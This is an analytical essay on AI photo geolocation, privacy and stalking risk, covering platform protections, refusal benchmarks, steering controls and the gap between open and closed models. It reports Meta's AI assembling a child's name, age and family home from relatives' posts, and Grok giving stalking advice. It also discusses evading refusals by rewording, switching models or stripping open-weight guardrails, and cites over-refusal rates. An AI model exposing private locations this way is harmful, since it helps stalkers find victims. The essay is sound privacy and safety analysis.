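Platforms could also run the protective software from the previous section on every photo. They have two advantages over individual users. They can apply the software's changes after compressing the photo, so compression won't weaken the protection. And if they keep the original, they can protect it again whenever a new model defeats the earlier protection, though this wouldn't change copies that strangers have already saved.

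Price is the obstacle to using GeoShift on every photo. At 6 cents a photo, a platform that received 100 million photos a day would pay $6 million a day, or about $2.2 billion a year. It would also add false details to users' photos that most of them never asked for. Offering the protection as an option, perhaps free to people who report a stalker, would cost far less and reach those with the most to lose.

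An automatic system would also miss some location clues. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, and faces vary much less than location clues do. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 random images and found 854 that showed real human faces where the detector had marked none. Most of these faces were small, but a tool that misses faces will surely also miss some of the bins and parking signs that models use. A record of what to hide can also be misused. CommonPool publishes the position of every face it detected, and anyone can use that list to extract the faces.

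### When the platform's own AI makes the inference

The discussion so far has treated the platform as a barrier between a person who posts and a stranger who uses someone else's model to locate them. A complaint about Meta in September 2026 showed that the platform can also do the locating itself.

Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car. Beneath the copy on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested the question, "Who's the child passenger?" When Robins clicked on it, the answer named the girl and her sister, who wasn't in the video. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the answer seemed to draw on years of posts, largely by grandparents and other relatives. A further answer gave the girls' ages, worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements.

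A suggestion to ask where Robins lived then appeared, although the video had no location attached to it. Tech Times UK's *'Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) reports that Robins said the AI combined old posts about her previous homes with newer information about her current one.

Meta said that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). Tech Times UK reports that a spokesperson also told Yahoo Tech that the feature bases its answers on information the user can already access, but that Robins should not have received those prompts.

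The details of the answers come from what Robins described and her screenshots. She was using her own account, so she could presumably see posts that her relatives had shared only with friends. If Meta's description is accurate, a stranger would have learned less, but would still have learned whatever the relatives had posted publicly. Meta's reported apology concerns the suggested questions and doesn't cover what happens when someone types the same question without a suggestion.

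Meta's defence depends on whether information was already accessible, which is too weak a test for a tool that compiles information. A grandmother who announces a birth to her friends doesn't mean to help anyone find out where the child lives ten years later. Hong and colleagues use the legal term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when facts about them are technically public but scattered and tedious to find. Robins's relatives had left her with that protection, but a few clicks with the AI removed it.

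On November 24, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that several states were investigating whether Muse had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. The investigation has not yet established that it did.

In a case like Robins's, the platform is clearly the least-cost avoider. It wrote the question, held the posts and produced the answer, so every attempt went through it. Dropping the suggestion would have almost no downside, because a person with a good reason to ask where someone lives doesn't need a prompt. Refusing to assemble the answer for a stranger would have a slightly larger downside, but the stranger would then have to read through years of a family's posts, and many would give up.

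The platform should also prevent its AI from reading the coordinates and IP addresses in its records. Otherwise, the AI might tell a stranger the coordinates that the platform had deleted from a photo. Nothing suggests that Meta's AI used such records to answer Robins.

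## How reliable are model developers' refusals?

Refusals are unreliable when someone asks where a photo was taken. In a 2026 test of 14 models, the best one gave the right amount of detail for 49.7% of photos, while a model that refused every question would have been right for about 40%. Developers have made models refuse far more reliably when asked to identify a stranger from a photo of their face, so part of the weakness comes from what developers chose to train models to refuse. Location is also harder because the same kind of answer is harmless for one photo and dangerous for another.

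### What the developers say

Soon after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, people began testing for fun whether it could work out where photos were taken. In response to TechCrunch's report on the trend, OpenAI said that visual reasoning helps with accessibility, research and finding locations in emergencies. It added that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. It did not say that a model should refuse to work out where a photo was taken.

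A month later, OpenAI demonstrated the ability. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that one of the company's models traced a street-level picture to a district in Bulgaria. The model also used the genus of a rabbit and the type of grass in a NASA photo to place it at Cape Canaveral.

OpenAI states a broader rule in *Privacy designed with intelligence*: it trains its models to decline requests for certain private information about individuals, even if that information is already public. This rule fits the problem the Electronic Privacy Information Center raises in *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, where a user supplies a name and the chatbot returns a home address. It fits photos less well, because the stranger who saved the haircut selfie may not give a name, and the answer he gets is a street, which doesn't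 look like a record about a person.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, also covers mistakes, such as sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person (OpenAI, 2025). A wrong home address would be a good example.

In 2025, Anthropic's and Google's usage policies prohibited customers from tracking people without their consent. These rules apply to users and are unlikely to deter a stalker. They also don't specify how a model should respond to a photo of a porch with the question "Where is it?" The models' actual responses are better evidence of how reliably they refuse, and these differ greatly between models.

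### Training, filters and account monitoring

To stop a request, developers can train the model to decline it, put a separate filter on the model's inputs or outputs, and watch accounts for patterns of misuse.

Training models to refuse can work well. OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 refused to identify people in photos every time in ordinary tests. In tests designed to get round the refusal, o3 refused 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the older o1.

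The card pairs this with a test of "ungrounded inference", or conclusions that the picture can't support, such as what job a woman has. Neither test covers location. Naming a street from a legible sign is a grounded inference, so a model could pass both tests and still tell a stranger where a photo was taken. o3 returned a usable address for 81% of the staged Californian photos in DoxBench.

Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless questions. In OpenAI's test of harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects, o3 answered 84% and refused the rest.

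A filter is a separate model that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. A developer can update it without retraining the main model. When Luo and colleagues tested Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, on their photos, it consistently labelled them safe. This isn't surprising, since a picture of a house with a three-word question contains no threat, weapon or nudity. A filter on answers might do better because a street address is easy to spot, but it would still have to distinguish a museum's address from a home address. Luo and colleagues also tried adding privacy instructions to the prompt, but the models then refused too many harmless questions and still answered risky ones.

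Account monitoring can use evidence that no single question contains, such as thirty photos of the same woman uploaded from one account over a week. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI describes detecting risks and acting on violations of its policies. Futurism quotes the company as saying that it may ban accounts, and that it may refer a case to the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

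This layer acts late, though, so the stalker may have the address before anyone reviews the conversation. It also requires a company to examine what its users write. Futurism asked how OpenAI would guard against people impersonating someone and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's home.

### Right level of detail for 1,200 photos

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues, VLM-GeoPrivacy, tests whether a model adjusts its answer depending on the photo. The researchers used a small model to search more than 100,000 images from public collections for those with people, sensitive events, personal details or private spaces. They then chose the harder cases by hand, such as photos with a small street sign in the background.

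Annotators answered seven questions about each of the 1,200 photos they kept. Six were about context: whether the place is distinctive, whether the photographer meant to show it, whether the photo captures a particular activity, whether a face is visible, whether the people in it are with the photographer, and whether it contains clues the photographer probably overlooked. The seventh was how much of the location a model should reveal. Annotators chose no location (or one broader than a country) for about 40% of the photos, the country or city for 20%, and the exact place for 39%.

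The researchers then asked the models where each photo was taken. Software and a second model graded the detail in each answer, and human checkers agreed with 96% of a sample of 640 grades. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Gave a location when it should have given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
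| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 67.5% |

(The last column counts only the photos labelled "no location".)

The models make opposite errors, although their figures in the first column are similar. GPT-5 revealed too much for nearly half the photos. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely did, but in almost two cases out of five it withheld detail that the annotators considered harmless.

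Yang and colleagues give an example of each error. In one, a model declines to give the exact location of a photo taken at the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas because a person is prominent in it. In the other, a model names the parliament building in Kyiv as the site of a protest, which could expose the protesters.

The models' caution is also often misplaced. The researchers looked more closely at five OpenAI models, and all of them were too vague more often than too precise when no face was visible or when the photographer evidently wanted to show the place. When faces were visible, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 were much more often too precise. The models were more careful with sensitive photos, but their caution increased less than the human annotators' did.

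Some models are better at judging how much to disclose about a photo's location than at keeping their answers to that level. Given a summary of the guidelines and a list of levels, GPT-5 chose the right level for 64.7% of the photos. When it answered the question directly, its answers matched the right level for 45.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.6% and 47.5%. The guidelines may account for some of the difference. Showing GPT-5 three similar photos with the right level marked also cut its rate of over-disclosure by 24.9%, so a developer could get part of the improvement without retraining the model.

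More capable models were not better at withholding precise locations. GPT-4.1 gave an overly precise location for 44.0% of the photos, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, did so for 29.5%. Yang and colleagues think the smaller model gives less precise answers because it is less certain of the location. If so, small models will be too precise more often as they get better at geography.

These rates are for plain questions. Models answer many of the questions they first decline when the asker rewords them, so a determined asker will get more answers than the table suggests.

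### When a model gives no address

DoxBench gives further evidence of how developers' choices differ. Luo and colleagues counted how often each model returned an address in the required format. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Photos for which it gave a usable address | Share of those addresses within 564 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 9% | 35% |
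| GPT-4o | 13% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 16% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 23% |

An answer may lack an address because the model refused to give one, responded that it couldn't determine the location, named only the city or ignored the format. The middle column alone therefore can't show how often models refused. Naming only the city would sometimes be the best possible answer.

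The last column gives a hint about which of these happened. When GPT-4o did answer, it was close almost half the time, as one would expect from a model that speaks up only when it is confident. Claude Opus 4 without extended reasoning gave an address for a quarter of the photos, yet those addresses were no more accurate than GPT-5's, although GPT-5 gave more than three times as many. That looks less like doubt and more like a reluctance unrelated to how well the model knew the place. (The models also differ in geographical skill, so this is only a hint.)

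Nor can company policy explain everything. GPT-4.1 gave an address for 83% of the photos and GPT-4o for 13%, and both are OpenAI's.

Whatever the reasons, the Claude models gave a casual asker the right neighbourhood about a quarter as often as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. They placed between 3% and 5% of all the photos within 564 metres, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same person could still try another company's chatbot.

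Newer models still answer questions about where a photo was taken. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol located so many Flickr photos that they can't have been refusing most requests. But those were general holiday and travel pictures, so the result doesn't show how the two models treat a photo of a private house.

### What the model can't see

Even a perfect assessment of a photo would not show who is asking about it. A homeowner can send a model a picture of their house to check what a stranger could learn from it. A man can copy the same picture from the account of a woman who has blocked him and send it with the same words.

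It is just as hard for a model to tell whether the person in a photo wants to be located. Yang and colleagues mention an influencer who posts a photo to promote a place and would be glad if everyone found it. The best models guessed correctly about 84% of the time whether photographers meant to show the place or a particular activity. But a photographer's intention doesn't show whether a bystander in the photo wants to be located.

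A developer that doesn't know why someone wants a photo located can still choose a sensible policy by considering everyone who might send that photo. Suppose that locating a house is worth $2 to an honest asker, that the model has a 20% chance of helping a stalker find it, and that a stalker who finds it would do $100,000 worth of harm. Answering a stalker then causes an expected loss of $20,000, which equals the value of 10,000 honest answers, so refusing is better if more than about one asker in 10,000 is a stalker. These figures are invented, and only developers have the logs needed to estimate the real share of stalkers. Locating a cathedral does almost no harm, so the model should answer almost anyone who asks.

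Refusals based on a user's stated intentions help only when the user is honest about them. Futurism's *Action Plan* describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave detailed advice on stalking. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts, and some encouraged the user to seek mental healthcare. As Futurism points out, a real predator is unlikely to introduce himself as a stalker. The four chatbots that refused had therefore handled only the easier case, in which the user reveals his intent.

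### Chatbots and requests useful to stalkers

A harder version made the news in October 2026, when *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) and other reports covered tests that asked chatbots questions that could help stalkers. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had already posted their study of these tests, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, in February. It covers GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built on such models for victims of partner abuse.

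The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the chatbots gave victims good advice. They gathered questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, some of which seemed to come from abusers. In one, the writer asked for spyware that works properly on a recent iPhone. The researchers kept 54 such questions in the final set of 193 and marked them as potentially adversarial.

All four chatbots gave answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee, the two designed for victims, answered two-thirds of the adversarial questions.

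The two-thirds figure comes from a very small sample. Prakash and colleagues graded GPT-4o on the full set of questions but the other three models on only 49 each. Only six of those 49 were adversarial, so "two-thirds" probably means four out of six. The study also catalogued 28 means of abuse, from keyloggers to GPS trackers, but didn't include working out a location from a photo. It is therefore evidence about refusals to help stalkers in general, and only indirectly about photos.

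The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude that the person asking was a victim of abuse who wanted to stay safe. The models had no way to check this claim. It was probably false for the adversarial questions, and an abuser would make the same claim.

Refusing every such request would fail people who tell the same story truthfully, such as a woman who suspects spyware on her phone and needs to know what it can do. Chatbots already help victims poorly. Prakash and colleagues found that experts rated 86% of the answers to genuine questions as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. Omissions were common. When people asked how a partner might be following them, the chatbots sometimes failed to mention that a phone he had lent them could be reporting their position. The researchers also point to parental-control apps, which do much the same as stalkerware and differ mainly in whether the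 person being watched has agreed.

### A usable signal inside the model

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues examined why models reveal too much. A model might be unable to distinguish private photos from public ones, or it might distinguish them but still reveal too much. The study tested four small open-weight models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, on the photos and labels from VLM-GeoPrivacy.

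As a model processes a photo and a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded this list just before the model began its answer and fitted a simple linear formula to predict the right level of detail from it. The formula's predictions were correct for 54–59% of the photos, while the models' own answers were at the right level for only 28–47%. The hidden states therefore contained some of the necessary information, but the models did not use it in their answers.

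The researchers then built a control that uses it. They found the direction in which the hidden state tends to move as the right answer changes from an exact place to a city to no location, and scored each new photo along it:

u = (h − h̄) · a

Here h is the hidden state for the photo and question, h̄ is the average hidden state over the example photos, and a is the direction. Two cut-off points divide the scores into three levels. If the score is high, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state as the model writes, which pushes the model towards a vaguer answer. If the score is low, it adds a different list that pushes the model towards more detail. If the score is in between, it adds nothing. The model's weights don't change.

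| Model | Right level, before → after | Too precise, before → after | Too vague, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% |

Three of the models made fewer errors of both kinds, so the control was not merely making them more cautious. Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt had much less effect, raising Qwen3.5-4B's score by 1.5 points and lowering Llama's by 3. The control lowered scores by less than 3 points in 11 of 12 checks of general ability.

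Many errors remain. Qwen3.5-4B still gave a location for 54% of the photos that called for none, down from 83%. Better judgement alone would not fix this, because even when the researchers supplied the correct level for every photo, the four models answered at that level only 65–74% of the time. Ordinary retraining beat the control on two of the models, reaching 64% with Qwen3.5-4B and 61% with Llama.

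The method looks weaker on DoxBench, where the researchers set the right level at "no location" for every photo of a private home and rebuilt the control from DoxBench examples. The best model's score rose from 21% to 44%, but a model that refused every question would have scored 64%, because 65 of the 101 test photos were labeled "no location".

A developer with a closed model could run such a control on its own servers, where users can't alter it, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out. The results from these four small models don't establish whether the same signal exists in much larger ones.

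### Refusing outright or answering less precisely

If models are this bad at choosing the right level of detail, developers might do better to stop them locating photos at all. In a rough comparison based on VLM-GeoPrivacy, a model that refused everything would never be too precise but would be too vague for about 60% of the photos. GPT-5 was too precise for 48% and too vague for 7%. If the two errors are equally bad, GPT-5 does slightly better, with 55 errors per 100 photos instead of 60. But if revealing too much is more than 1.1 times as bad as revealing too little, refusing everything is better. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold is about 1.8.

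Most people would surely say that exposing a protester is more than twice as bad as failing to name a casino. By that standard, refusing every request would work better on these photos than any model in the table did. The comparison favours refusal in one respect, because Yang and colleagues sought out sensitive pictures. Harmless photos probably make up a much larger share of everything people upload, and a blanket refusal would be wrong for each of them.

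A blanket refusal would also disable some tools that protect people. The app that Ma and colleagues tested warns people who post photos by asking GPT-4 where the photos were taken, and Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak uses a model to check whether its edits have worked. The woman on her front step would lose an easy way to find out what her picture reveals.

One compromise is a fixed limit that lets the model name a city but nothing narrower. This is easy to enforce and would stop most strangers from turning up at someone's door. Yang and colleagues object that such a limit ignores context. The model would withhold the name of a famous landmark but still reveal which city a protest took place in.

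The limit makes more sense as a default for doubtful cases. A model could identify landmarks and other public places exactly, name nothing more specific than the city for homes and for strangers who are prominent in the picture, and give no location for photos of children or protests. This would require it to recognise a house, a child or a crowd with placards, which is easier than inferring the photographer's intent. If it couldn't classify a photo, it would name only the city. Developers could make exceptions for verified rescue teams and verified makers of protective tools.

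A rule that lets models name a city but not a street would fail some people even if models always followed it. For most people, the city reveals little because their friends, colleagues and followers already know it. But a woman who has moved across the country to escape a violent partner may need to keep the city itself secret. A photo of her new front step looks like anyone else's, and if a model names the city, her partner can start looking there even without the street.

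## How much do refusals still prevent once open-weight models can do the same?

Refusals still prevent some harm, mostly by stopping people who give up after one refusal. In most tests, open-weight models identify the right street much less often than the best closed models do, although the gap is smaller for identifying the country. For now, someone who is refused would usually get better results from another company's chatbot than from an open-weight model.

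### The erosion argument

Wu and colleagues write in *GeoCloak* that an attacker "can simply turn to an unguarded model". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A refusal affects only the people who use that developer's service.
2. An open-weight model that locates photos equally well gives them another way to get the answer.
3. If the open-weight model refuses too, anyone who holds its weights can remove the refusals.
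4. So a refusal stops only those who find switching more trouble than the answer is worth.

A refusal applies only within one company's service, which is a problem even without open weights. Wu and colleagues asked five models to locate photos, first with a plain question and then with a two-stage method that lists the clues before guessing. OpenAI's o3 often refused under the two-stage method, and the share of photos for which it named the right city fell from 46.9% to 38.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same photos and method, named the right city for 48.9%. A user whose request o3 refused could have asked Gemini instead, or asked o3 the plain question.

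People can also remove an open model's guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), but many users wouldn't need to. Llama 4 Maverick, as Meta released it, gave a usable address for 89% of the DoxBench photos. In the test by Yang and colleagues, five of the six open-weight models answered at the right level of detail for 43–47% of photos, compared with 45–50% for the closed models. Removing guardrails would matter more if a company released an open-weight model that reliably withheld home addresses, because users could undo that protection.

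The argument therefore depends on whether an open-weight model is good enough, and on how much trouble it is to switch.

### The gap in general ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, lagged by 177 days.

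These figures grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The figures also leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, but a stalker can't use those.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its reports collected under *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for a test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The furniture test is probably more relevant here because it requires a model to reason about what it sees.

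*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis written some time after January 2025, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Most of the photo sets that researchers use to test how well models identify locations are also public, so those tests may overstate how well open models perform.

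### The gap in photo location

General benchmark scores are a better guide to how well a model infers locations from text than from photos, because inference from text relies on much the same reading and reasoning that the benchmarks test. To locate a photo, a model also has to know what places look like, so models need a separate comparison on that task.

Some models that researchers describe as open may not be. Luo and colleagues call Alibaba's QvQ-Max open-source, but they give only its name and no source for the weights, and it is unclear whether Alibaba ever released them. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Plus, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted version of a model with 397 billion parameters. The hosted version may differ from anything people can download. The table leaves out both and uses Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, whose weights Alibaba published.

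Grainge and colleagues reported the GPTGeoChat results, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the GeoBench and IMAGEO-2 results in *Thinking with Map*, and Jiang, Li and colleagues reported the results for the Foursquare photos. None of the models in the GeoBench, IMAGEO-2 and Foursquare rows had map tools.

| Photos | Within | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat | 1 km | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 36% | GPT-4.1: 61% |
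| GeoBench | 500 m | Qwen3-VL-235B: 19% | GPT-5: 33% |
| GeoBench | 25 km | Qwen3-VL-235B: 72% | GPT-5: 63% |
| IMAGEO-2 | 500 m | Qwen3-VL-235B: 2% | GPT-5: 11% |
| IMAGEO-2 | 25 km | Qwen3-VL-235B: 16% | GPT-5: 33% |
| Foursquare | 500 m | Qwen3-VL-235B: 2% | GPT-5.5: 5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 11% |
| Foursquare | 750 km | Qwen3-VL-235B: 65% | GPT-5.5: 68%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77% |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL, since both came out in the second half of 2025. GPT-5 located photos to within 500 metres far more often than Qwen3-VL did. So did o3, which scored 33% on GeoBench and 10% on IMAGEO-2 and was about five months older than Qwen3-VL. The open model was therefore more than five months behind at street level. At 25 km, the two photo sets give conflicting results.

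The evidence that open models nearly match closed ones is weaker than it looks. *GeoVista* (2025) reports that its small open model performs on par with closed models on most measures, but the test set, GeoBench, was built by the same team. Wu and colleagues found that GeoVista named the right city about as often as GPT-5.4 on GeoBench (64% and 63%), but was 5 to 10 points behind on three other test sets.

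*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B placed 36.4% of one set of Flickr photos within 25 km, nearly as many as GPT-5.2 at 37.8%. But it also reports only 20.7% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, while Jiang, Li and colleagues measured 51.2% for that model on the same photos, so something in the first paper's setup probably lowered the closed models' scores. *Learning to Wander* (2026) more cautiously finds that closed models still lead but the gap is narrowing, which fits the other results better.

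The newest test, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, exaggerates the gap because the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B was well over a year older than Gemini-3.8-Flash. Qwen placed only 3.0% of the Flickr photos within 1 km of their true location, against 24.3% for Gemini. None of these tests includes Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo, so today's gap could be smaller than the table shows.

### What map search adds

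A weaker model can make up much of the difference with better tools. Ji and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-30B search maps, look up businesses and compare its guesses with satellite images. It placed 12% of the GeoBench photos within 500 metres without these tools and 50% with them. The figure rose to 58% after further training and with a second model choosing among four attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, which could use Google's search and maps, placed 38%.

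Several things weaken that result somewhat. Gemini placed only 59% of the photos within 750 km of their true location, so it probably gave no usable answer for many of them. Several of the researchers work for the mapping arm of Alibaba, the company that makes Qwen. The trained agent's lead was smaller on IMAGEO-2 (21% to 16%), and its training had included other photos from the same collection. Searching for businesses also helps most when a photo shows one, and a picture of a front porch usually doesn't.

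Still, the jump from 12% to 50% came before any extra training. A capable programmer with an open model and access to a map service may already do better than a casual user of a leading chatbot, at least on photos with shops in them. (The agent sent its map queries to AMAP and Google Maps, so even a model running at home would leave a trail with somebody.)

### The formula at high substitution

It helps to split the substitution rate in two:

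**Substitution rate = share who try another route × share of those who succeed**

On the Foursquare photos, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right spot to within 500 metres more than four times as often as Qwen3-VL. Even if every blocked Gemini user switched to Qwen3-VL without map tools, they would recover at most 22% of the correct answers they lost. On GeoBench, the limit for people switching from GPT-5 is 58%. These limits don't apply to someone who sets up map search or opens another closed chatbot that answers.

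In the earlier invented example, a developer's refusals prevent $4 million of harm before anyone switches to an open-weight model. The refusals cost $1 million, including $800,000 in lost value from 400,000 harmless questions that the developer's model also refuses to answer.

| Substitution rate | Harm prevented | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 50% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
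| 75% | $1.0 million | zero |
| 90% | $0.4 million | −$0.6 million |

Above 75% substitution, the refusals do more harm than good. That threshold depends heavily on how many honest people the developer turns away and how much an answer is worth to them. Suppose the developer refused exact locations only for private homes, still stopped the same attempts, and turned away 40,000 harmless questions instead of 400,000. The cost would fall to $280,000, and the refusals would be worth having until substitution reached 93%. If it instead kept refusing all 400,000 and each answer was worth $8 to the person asking, the refusals would stop being worth having at 15%. Substitution is therefore a much stronger argument against a blanket refusal than against a narrow one.

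### Who would switch?

Yang and colleagues distinguish everyday users who ask one simple question, experts who narrow down the answer over several turns without meaning harm, and malicious experts who write prompts to defeat the safeguards. This leaves out malicious people with no particular skill, such as a man who is furious with his ex-girlfriend and has a chatbot on his phone. Luo and colleagues imagine an attacker who is not an expert at locating photos but is still "technically proficient".

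The following table is a judgement about four kinds of asker, and the last column in particular is a guess.

| Asker | Skill and equipment | Patience | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious asker | A phone and a chatbot | A minute or two | Gives up, and would seldom have done harm |
| Impulsive abuser | A phone and a chatbot | Until the anger passes | Often gives up, or tries one more chatbot |
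| Determined stalker | Can follow instructions; may own a powerful computer | Weeks or months | Tries other services, then open models, then searches by hand |
| Organised profiler | Programmers and rented servers | As long as it pays | Has probably chosen an open model already |

The determined stalker who attacked Ena Matsuoka found her without AI. An organised profiler with a million photos to process may never encounter a refusal, because they have good reasons to avoid a service that charges for each photo and can close their account.

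Nobody seems to have tracked what people do after a chatbot refuses them. AI developers could learn part of this from their logs, such as how many users rephrase the question and how many drop it, but not who goes to a competitor.

The closest evidence is about honest users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed about 1,400 developers. As obstacles to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing and 23% named the difficulty of installing, hosting or scaling them, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers also got open models into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. An angry man with a phone probably has less expertise and money than these developers, but his task is also easier, because he needs to locate only one photo and they were building products that have to run reliably for many customers.

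Hardware is an obstacle only for the best models. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single graphics card scores 23 points below the top model on a general index. Hardware limits only delay someone willing to wait, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within about a year.

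People can also use open-weight models without owning the hardware to run them. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards questions to models hosted elsewhere, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. Using one there requires an account and a payment card, and the companies that handle the question could still log or filter it.

To see why the mix of askers matters, suppose the $4 million of blocked harm comes from 4,000 attempts:

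| Asker | Attempts | Harm per success | Share who get the answer elsewhere | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive abuser | 2,400 | $500 | 10% | $1.08 million |
| Determined stalker | 1,200 | $2,000 | 80% | $0.48 million |
| Organised profiler | 400 | $1,000 | 100% | zero |

With these numbers, which are also invented, refusals prevent $1.56 million of harm, enough to justify their $1 million cost, although most of the harm still happens. More than two-thirds of the benefit comes from stopping impulsive abusers. If somebody releases a free phone app that locates any photo with an open model, and 60% of the impulsive abusers use it after a refusal, the refusals would prevent only $0.96 million of harm, less than they cost. The app needn't be any better than the tools a programmer could already build, as long as it is easier to use.

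### Would refusals burden only honest users?

If apps like that became common, refusals could block people with harmless reasons more often than stalkers. A stalker would install the app, while a journalist checking where a video came from, or a woman who wants to know what her own photo reveals, would be more likely to stay with a well-known chatbot and be refused. A larger share of the people who still got exact addresses would then have bad motives. Refusals might even make things worse if people heard that AI won't reveal where they live and posted more freely as a result.

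A refusal can still prevent harm even if it is easy to get around. Most people ask the assistant they already use, and someone acting on a bad impulse may not look for another. Developers switch models much more readily than most people, yet in Mozilla's survey 71% of them still use closed models, while 79% use open ones. A refusal can also lead the person to a model that is less likely to find the street.

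But people do switch models when it's easy. On OpenRouter, switching can be as simple as changing a name in a line of code. Google's models led the service in weekly requests for 51 weeks, until models from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook them in August 2026.

Default refusals seem to stop impulsive people but not determined ones, so a narrow refusal is still worth having for now. It makes sense to refuse to give the exact location of a home, because open models are worst at finding it and a correct answer is most dangerous there. Refusing to name the country achieves very little, because an open model will usually get it right.

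Other closed chatbots are the weakest point today. As long as one leading service gives addresses freely, a rival's refusal delays the asker by only about a minute. If all the leading services withheld the exact location of homes, people would have to fall back on open models, and the gap between open and closed models at 500 metres would begin to protect people. Each developer's refusals therefore prevent more when its competitors also refuse, and a developer that looks only at its own results will underestimate their value.

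Even then, refusals would do little for a woman who has fled a violent partner and needs to keep her city secret, because the gap between open and closed models is smaller when identifying a city than when identifying a street.

### Photos that are already online

At first, no model can tell where a photo was taken. Later a closed model may be able to, and then an open-weight model may too. Refusals protect the photo only during the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

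If open-weight models take three to seven months to catch up with closed ones, as general estimates suggest, that lag is short compared with how long an address stays accurate. For someone who lives in the same house for five years, it is between 5% and 12% of that time. The lag may be longer for exact locations, and some photos will never reveal enough for any model to place them. For other photos, a refusal today won't prevent someone from using an open model released later.

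Open-weight models that can locate photos affect old photos as much as new ones. Someone who posted a picture in 2019 was unknowingly relying on that year's models being poor at working out where it was taken. Once an open-weight model can do this, the location stays exposed for as long as copies of both the picture and the model exist.

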